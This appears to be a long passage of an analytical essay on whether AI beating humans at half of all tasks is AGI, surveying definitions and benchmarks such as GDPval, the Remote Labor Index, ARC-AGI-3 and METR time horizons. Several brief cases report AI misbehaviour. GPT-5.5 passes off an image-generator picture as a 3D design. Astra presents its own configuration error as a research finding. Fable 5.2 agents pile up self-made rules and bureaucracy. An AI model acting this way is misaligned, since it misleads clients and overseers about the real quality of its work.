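The formula rewards learning because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to find out by acting. Genewein and colleagues therefore say the formula should be used to score a learning method over its whole lifetime, not a language model that has finished training.

The formula would give a score to a system that beats humans at half of all tasks, but it wouldn't settle whether the system is generally intelligent, because Legg and Hutter set no threshold. Genewein and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it makes intelligence a continuum. But we can infer very little about a system's score from the fact that it beats people at half of all human tasks. The formula gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to simulate, so a hospital ward would have almost no weight. Most of the total score comes from simple environments that aren't part of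 anyone's job. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", but then someone has to decide which tasks those are.

Legg and Hutter's measure is also hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach the true value but never finish calculating it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's reasoning for the weights, which relies on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Without that principle, their formula is one weighting among many. People who accept the formula can still assign different weights, because the length of the shortest program depends on the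 programming language.

### Learning efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. Chollet thinks skill alone is a poor measure because developers can raise it as far as they like with built-in knowledge or training data.

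Chollet uses chess as an example. No one is born knowing how to play, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn many other things. A chess program may owe its strength entirely to its programmers. He concludes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range.

Suppose two systems beat humans at the same half of all tasks, but one needed ten examples of each task and the other needed ten million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. We would need to know how much prior knowledge and how many examples each system needed before we could say whether either is generally intelligent.

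### A bundle of narrow programs

A hypothetical company writes 9,419 separate programs, one for each task in half of O*NET's task file, and sells them as a single product with a menu. Each program beats skilled workers at its own task and can do nothing else. The product has a task coverage of one half, but it has no general intelligence, because it is only a collection of narrow tools. If that is right, covering half of all tasks is not enough for general intelligence. The same argument applies to a bundle that covers 90%.

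Having specialised parts can't disqualify a system from general intelligence, because the human mind could also be a bundle of them. Chollet names Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as the most prominent supporter of the view that the mind is a large collection of specialised routines. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some modern language models send each query to a specialised part of the network. But people can also use their abilities on a task they have never met before, whereas the company's product offers nothing for the 9,420th task.

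A better objection is that nobody could build the bundle. The task "advising others on health and safety", for example, covers buildings, machines and people that no programmer could list in advance. In 1958 the computer scientist R. M. Friedberg wrote, in a passage Chollet quotes, that to make a machine practise a profession we must either turn the work into an exact science or build a machine that doesn't need precise instructions. Few professions have become exact sciences, so a system that beat skilled workers at half of all tasks would almost certainly have to be flexible within those tasks, and some of that flexibility would probably carry over to others. High coverage can therefore be good evidence of generality, even though the bundle shows that the two are different.

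We could find out more by trying to teach the system the tasks it loses, with the same three months of instruction and practice in each that a human trainee would get. The bundle would still cover 50% of tasks afterward, while a system that could learn might reach 80%. For a fair test, we would leave out tasks the system can't attempt without a body, such as plastering a wall, because they wouldn't show whether it could learn.

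*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) distinguishes covering many tasks from adapting to a new one without a person redesigning or retuning the system. If engineers raise a system's coverage from 50% to 80% of tasks by retraining it on millions of new examples, they have done much of the adapting. If the system reaches 80% through ordinary instruction, someone who defines AGI by learning could have called it AGI at 50%, though Hinton's definition would still exclude it at 80%.

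### The case for saying yes

No individual can do half of all human tasks as well as the people who do them for a living. Someone who had worked as a nurse, a lawyer and an electrician would be skilled at only a tiny fraction of the 18,838 tasks in O*NET. If we call that person generally intelligent, it seems inconsistent to deny the term to a machine because it can do only half of all tasks.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, used a similar argument in *Nature* in February 2026 to claim that current models already have human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they look for competence in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They do not require perfection, mastery of everything, or a human way of thinking.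 In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

They propose three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They think leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unreasonable to demand the third tier from a machine when we don't demand it from people.

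They apply the same test of fairness to other objections. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories and biases. Language models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Businesses want AI to be perfectly reliable and profitable, but those are possible results of general intelligence, not part of its definition.

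By this standard, a system that beat humans at half of all tasks would qualify if its strengths included conversation, science and practical reasoning. But the comparison with individual people shows only that someone can be generally intelligent while being unable to do half of all tasks at a professional standard. It doesn't show that being able to do half is enough, and the bundle of programs suggests that it isn't. The nurse in the example could also have trained for many other jobs, and she can do most everyday things passably without training. So the comparison supports calling the machine general if its failures resemble her inability to fly an airliner, but not if they resemble an inability to keep a week's appointments in order.

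### Replies to the claim that AGI is here

Todd answers the general claim that AGI has arrived, without discussing the *Nature* essay. Like Morris and colleagues, he would compare AI with skilled people rather than randomly chosen ones. He also lists things that almost all humans did better than the models of early 2026, including managing a project that takes more than a couple of days, dealing with someone trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over longer than about a week. The list may be shorter for newer models, but the objection applies to any system with such failures, however good it is at other tasks.

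He also has a practical reason for setting the bar at human level across nearly all tasks. In his view, AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while AI that could do almost everything would be more like an addition to the workforce. If we call today's systems AGI, people may conclude that AGI isn't a big deal and be unprepared for more capable systems. This is an argument about what the term is useful for, and it assumes that AI must be able to do nearly all tasks to have large effects.

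Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues mistake high test scores for the flexible, reliable competence that "AGI" originally meant. In one experiment they describe, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. A model could therefore match people on such a test and still do worse when it is important to recognize that the evidence is insufficient.

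The complaint about tests doesn't apply to a half-coverage system, which by definition beats people at the tasks themselves, but the complaint about flexibility still does, because winning half of all tasks doesn't guarantee that the system could handle a new one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also play down AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of existing techniques on problems that were sometimes merely obscure. That argument has become less convincing given the AI runs that Genewein and colleagues mention, which produced a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

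Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the essay relies on functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. If functionalism is wrong, no list of completed tasks can establish intelligence, even if it covers all human work instead of half. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by defining AGI in terms of capabilities alone, which leaves open whether such a system thinks.

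*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, finds that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second phrase has acquired meanings that the first lacks, including OpenAI's condition about economically valuable work. A system that beats humans at half of all tasks might have general intelligence in the sense that a person does and still not be AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

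### Whether anything is general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think that no definition of AGI works because nothing is general, humans included. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and we fail to notice what we can't do. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, is not objectively good at chess, because a program on an ordinary computer can play far better. Some animals also navigate by echo far better than people can.

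Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. An educated adult can do a wide range of things, and humanity as a whole can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both reasons circular, because people chose the tasks by which they judge themselves. Hassabis replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks the brain is general in the way a computer is, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data and can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

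They are right about the set of all possible problems, but few people mean that set when they ask whether an AI system is general. Goertzel had already accepted that no real intelligence is totally general. If "general" applied only to a system that can do everything, no system would qualify, and we would need another word to distinguish a person from a chess program.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that trying to do everything is inefficient. A system with limited energy and computing power will do better at protein folding if it doesn't also have to fold laundry. On this view, it could be sensible for a system to lose at half of all tasks and leave those to other machines or people.

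Instead, they propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. Their definition drops the word "general" but still covers a very demanding range of tasks. A system that beats humans at half of all tasks would meet it only if it could learn to beat them at the other half too, which is more than OpenAI's charter requires.

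### Dropping the term or the goal

The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that people should stop using "AGI" because the term no longer communicates anything definite. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud. When AI could do only narrow tasks, the cloud was far away, and it was enough to point in its direction. Progress since then has been so uneven that today's systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. If abilities had improved evenly, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

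A system that beats humans at half of all tasks would meet Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, fail Hinton's test in most versions, and come within one task of meeting OpenAI's definition. People using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Toner suggests that anyone who expects a sudden change in the world should name the development that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. We can't tell from the coverage figure whether a system has reached any of these points. Todd also recommends naming precise milestones, though he thinks "AGI" has an established meaning that current systems don't meet.

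In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal as well as to the term. Much like Toner, they argue that a shared term creates an illusion of agreement. They also argue that definitions of intelligence contain judgements about which abilities are worth having, even when researchers present them as purely technical. They think commercial incentives have helped to spread definitions based on economic value, which they regard as a poorly justified basis for choosing what to research.

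Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. A laboratory that aimed to cover half of all tasks would have a clearer target than one that aimed at AGI, but it could meet that target with any half. It could automate record-keeping and leave nursing to people, or do the reverse, and reach the same percentage. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

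## What tests of current AI systems show

Nobody has tested an AI system on a complete list of human tasks, so we have no direct measurement of the share any system can do. Researchers have instead tested systems on samples of mental abilities or paid work. The same model can score above 80% on one of these tests and below 10% on another.

### Averaging ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* a weight of 10%. On their scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The table rescales their results so that full marks on any ability count as 100.

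| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |
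| **Minimum** | **0** | **0** |

GPT-5 looks slightly more than halfway to general intelligence by its average score, but it gets full marks on only two of the ten abilities. If we counted abilities the way we count tasks, its coverage would be 20%. It also scores zero for storing long-term memories. A model with this weakness might write a good report for a client, then repeat its mistakes in the next one even after the client had corrected them.

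Ten scores of 50 have the same average as five scores of 100 and five of 0. We could tell the two cases apart by taking the lowest score, which is 50 in the first case and 0 in the second. This minimum rule fits the idea that a general intelligence has no serious gaps, but it tracks progress poorly. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0 under it, although GPT-5 does better on seven of the ten abilities. The rule is also sensitive to how psychologists divide the mind into abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated storing and retrieving memories as one ability, GPT-5's minimum would have risen from 0 to 20, but its average only from 57 to 61.

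Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise that uses a whole family of averages:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Each s is one of the ten scores. When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p approaches minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. These figures come from slightly earlier data, in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%.

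The 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how to handle scores of zero. When p is zero or negative, a single zero would make M(p) zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, GPT-5 scores 16%, but it would score about 8% if that number were a thousand times smaller. One weakness can still matter a lot under this method. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 would add only 3 points to its ordinary average but would lift its geometric mean above 50%.

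The project page of *A Definition of AGI* lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zero for memory storage may be out of date. OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model can keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues might regard this as a workaround for missing memory. They caution that their score does not directly predict automation, because they did not test specialised job skills or physical skills.

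### A profile instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework developed at Google DeepMind. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people that the system outperforms, without combining these into a total score.

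Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. Most people have such a weakness too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but it must be less than half because only half of adults are above the median on any one faculty. A half-coverage system could therefore fall below the median on one faculty and still have a more even profile than many of the people it competes with.

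No real AI system has a profile yet, and the ones in the paper are invented examples. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Whether one ability lies behind the scores

If a model's scores on a few tests reliably predicted how well it did everything else, we could estimate its task coverage from a small sample. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single general factor, g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people's scores.

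*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for a similar factor in 39 AI models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five main tests, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Among those 19, one factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores, far more than in people.

This does not mean AI models are more generally intelligent than people. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which makes the tests look closely related. Testing children aged five to fifteen together would give the same result, because the older ones would do better at both reading and arithmetic. Developers also train models on similar data and try to do well on the same well-known tests. Krakauer acknowledges these problems.

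The factor may also have weakened. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the differences among eight models from the year up to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that models trained to reason at length have begun to pull ahead in mathematics without a matching advantage in factual knowledge. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this.

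Even a very strong general factor would not show that a system is general, because it describes how models differ from one another, not how they compare with people. Suppose ten models all fail at the same half of human tasks and rank in the same order on every task in the other half. A single factor would explain all the differences between them, yet none could do more than half of the tasks.

### Comparing AI with paid professionals

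GDPval, in which experts compare models' work with that of professionals, comes closer to measuring task coverage. Professionals from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP wrote the assignments based on their own work. In the first results, the best model's work matched or beat the professionals' in 47.6% of comparisons. The best score later rose to roughly 74%.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and models may have become better at those particular tasks than at similar ones. Mercor, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, wrote an extended set and kept it private. Five models that scored between 79% and 86% on the public tasks scored between 58% and 65% on the private ones. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five and the highest private score. We would expect harder tasks alone to lower all the scores without changing their order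 much, so the change in order suggests that some models had an advantage on the public tasks.

The most recent ranking of AI models on GDPval tasks comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It compares the models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they do better or worse than the professionals. The ranking uses Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by a model with 1857. Under the usual Elo formula, the leader would win about 51% of comparisons between the two.

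### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index from work that clients had bought. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes an index of 240 projects by 358 freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Together the projects are worth more than $144,000, or about $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

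An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. For newer models, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. These results date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best models can probably do more now.

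Fable 5's rate corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects. To get the best work from each model, the testers allowed up to 24 hours per project, provided more than 30 professional programs, and had a second agent criticise the work so that the first could improve it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two models, so its lead may partly reflect the extra money.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent as the judge. After the testers calibrated it on older AI models, the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and make realistic pictures from a 3D model. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around to notice this, which is the kind of work that AI agents still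 do badly.

### Why the two results differ so much

Two models have results on both tests:

| Model | GDPval, public tasks | GDPval, Mercor's private tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |

Differences between models therefore can't explain the gap. The treatment of ties can't either, because both tests count matching the professional's work as a success.

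One cause is how detailed the instructions are. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, points out that GDPval's assignments are detailed and self-contained and need little unwritten knowledge. Freelance clients often leave a lot unsaid. Someone who orders an animated advertisement may not specify the pace, style or target customer, so a professional has to make sensible choices or ask. Writing a full specification is part of the job, and in GDPval a person has already done it.

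The tests also cover different fields. The freelance projects include a lot of 3D modelling, video and sound work, which requires an AI system to look at or listen to its own output and operate complicated programs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well AI systems would do jobs that consist mainly of writing and spreadsheets.

The Center for AI Safety found that models did not fail more often on its longer freelance projects. They failed at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some jobs that take a person hours. On software tasks, by contrast, models tend to fail more often as the work gets longer, and researchers use this pattern to estimate a model's time horizon.

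A client can also reject a project because of one bad part. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work from their own organisation, Epoch AI. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). For each task, the testers had a list of the requirements they would expect an employee's work to meet. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

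In its pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Much of the work in a report with an error like this may be sound, but nobody could publish it without redoing the experiment.

The count of zero tasks somewhat understates what AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops every task that AI has mastered, the share of its tasks that AI can do will always be close to zero. Still, newer models have not passed the remaining tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees.

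### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that, in his personal view, AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, stated it as a fact. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, from Turing's imitation game to the ten tasks of Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. It found evidence of ability in several areas but also many gaps in the evidence. For the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the other proposals.

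It also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which was still subject to independent scrutiny. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The same mistake could inflate a coverage figure. If one model beats humans at 30% of tasks and a second at a different 20%, a company can say that its models together beat humans at half, though no single model does.

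OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, though this was the highest score OpenAI listed for the test. None of these scores comes with a human result, so 41.4% could be better or worse than a skilled worker would do. Even where Astra led overall, Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it was behind Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's combined measure of software engineering.

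The result that most impressed observers was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must work out the controls, the rules and even the aim by trial and error. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes the human comparison. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and people can solve all of them. For each level, it took the median number of moves among the players who finished. This group is stronger than the public as a whole because it excludes anyone who gave up or failed.

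Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels. Only months earlier, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models.

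Astra's score varied widely with the test settings. In the standard setup, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on Astra's reasoning effort. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%. Estimates of the share of such games Astra can win could therefore range from about a sixth to nearly all.

The higher figure is the better guide to what Astra can do for a user. The people in the study kept their memories between moves, so the adapter made the comparison fairer. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a whole system, with its built-in tools, instead of a bare model, although they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that setup.

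ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real situations. But Astra's result partly answers the objection that models succeed only at what they have practised. The games were new to Astra, and it learned them in fewer moves than most of the human players who succeeded. We would expect a bundle of narrow programs to fail this test completely, however many tasks it covered.

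### Jagged AGI

Wharton professor Ethan Mollick began using the phrase "Jagged AGI" in April 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he applied it to models that were superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work, but so unreliable that users often needed expertise to know when to trust them. In November 2026, Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using AGI to mean an AI that matches most human experts in most intellectual work done at a computer.

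Mollick gave the model a series of unusual assignments. From one instruction, it turned a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it. When he asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned public works. It read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and it estimated the chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped the experiment before the business had any customers.

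The weaknesses he found were mostly in taste and judgement. He asked the model for an enjoyable website about a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but very dull, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model could fix each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) recounts another case, a project to build 3D worlds. A team of agents led by Fable 5.2 built 328 worlds in two days, and Mollick then told it to stop making new ones and polish those it had. Over the following days, the agents carried out the instruction thoroughly but with no sense of when to stop, writing themselves 87,000 words of rules and setting up an internal bureaucracy.

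Mollick's examples are good evidence of what Fable 5.2 can do, but they can't show what share of all work it can do. He chose the assignments and judged most of the results himself, and no human experts attempted the same work for comparison. His definition also leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. He notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs, so a system could meet his definition and still beat humans at fewer than half of all tasks.

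Mollick's observations also raise a problem for the idea of a system that beats humans at half of all tasks and loses at the rest, because he found the gaps inside individual tasks. Fable 5.2 did most of the literature website very well but failed to make it pleasant to read. If nearly every task has a part that the model fails at, a model could do most of the work in the economy and still beat humans at almost no whole tasks, as happened on a small scale at Epoch AI.

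### What the samples leave out

The choice of tasks affects the results of all these tests. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, such as chip design, quantitative trading and drug-related biology. They did not use official lists of occupations, and they left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. Scores on GDPval, which includes government and real estate, are several times higher. Neither test uses a set of tasks that represents work as a whole.

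Most of the tests leave out manual work. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that tests robot software, gives some idea of progress there. On five sets of robot tasks, the share that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026. This measure is similar in form to task coverage, but Playground does not compare the robots with workers. General language models now control robots better than any program designed specifically to do so. Playground adds, however, that the robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

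To estimate task coverage properly, researchers would need a random sample of tasks. They could draw 400 from O*NET, making each task's chance of selection proportional to the hours people spend on it, and have both the system and a skilled worker do every one. If the system won half of them, its true coverage would very probably lie between 45% and 55%. The Remote Labor Index has not many fewer projects than this sample has tasks, so size is not the main obstacle.

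Many tasks would not produce anything that judges could compare side by side, such as a nurse calming a frightened patient, a foreman keeping a building site safe, or a manager spending a year repairing relations with a supplier. Researchers could test a system on such work only by letting it do the job for a while and seeing how often things went wrong.

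## How reliable and how cheap a system must be to take over a task

An employer can lose money by giving a task to an AI system that beats people at it. Suppose clients prefer a system's contracts to a lawyer's in 70 comparisons out of 100, but 5% of the system's contracts contain an error that makes them worthless, compared with 1% of the lawyer's. The lawyer may still be the better choice. Conversely, a system that fails at a task most of the time can be worth using if each attempt is cheap and a person can quickly see whether it worked.

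### How errors build up

Most work takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and nobody corrects any mistakes. The probability that it completes n steps without an error is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps after which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | About 14 |
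| 99% | 82% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | About 693 |

Raising a system's reliability from 95% to 99% per step more than doubles its chance of finishing a 20-step job. A further increase to 99.9% lets it handle jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

People make mistakes too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. At those rates, uncorrected errors would spoil 10% to 18% of 20-step jobs. People prevent many of these failures by noticing and fixing their mistakes, and an AI system can do the same. If it makes an error in 5% of steps but catches and repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of steps end up wrong, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. METR's *Measuring AI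 Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in what models can do mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

But the steps of a real job are rarely independent. If a system gets 5% of steps wrong, but all the errors fall in one job out of every 20, it completes 95% of its jobs, not the 36% expected for 20-step jobs with independent errors. So a system's success rate on single steps isn't enough to predict how it will do on long jobs, and researchers have to test it on those directly.

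### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model itself spends working.

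To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it relies on estimates. Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

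The paper that introduced the measure put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three eight-hour working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

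The length of task an AI system can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. According to METR's note from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours with 50% success, but at 80% success it could only handle tasks that take people a little over 1 hour.

These figures are much less exact than they look. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and excluding those it had made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours. The growth rate is more certain. In ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those times could make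 the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

If a system ran the same risk of failure in every hour of a task, we could calculate its 80% horizon from its 50% horizon:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × 50% horizon

For Opus 4.6, this gives 3.9 hours, over three times the figure METR obtained from its curve. The model therefore fails at short tasks more often than it would if its risk of failure per hour were constant.

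One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can finish a 10-hour task but fail a 20-minute one that requires an ability it lacks.

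Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

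Part of the gap may come from METR's method. Its curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A constant risk of failure per hour would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the gap disappears. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also lower the 80% horizon.

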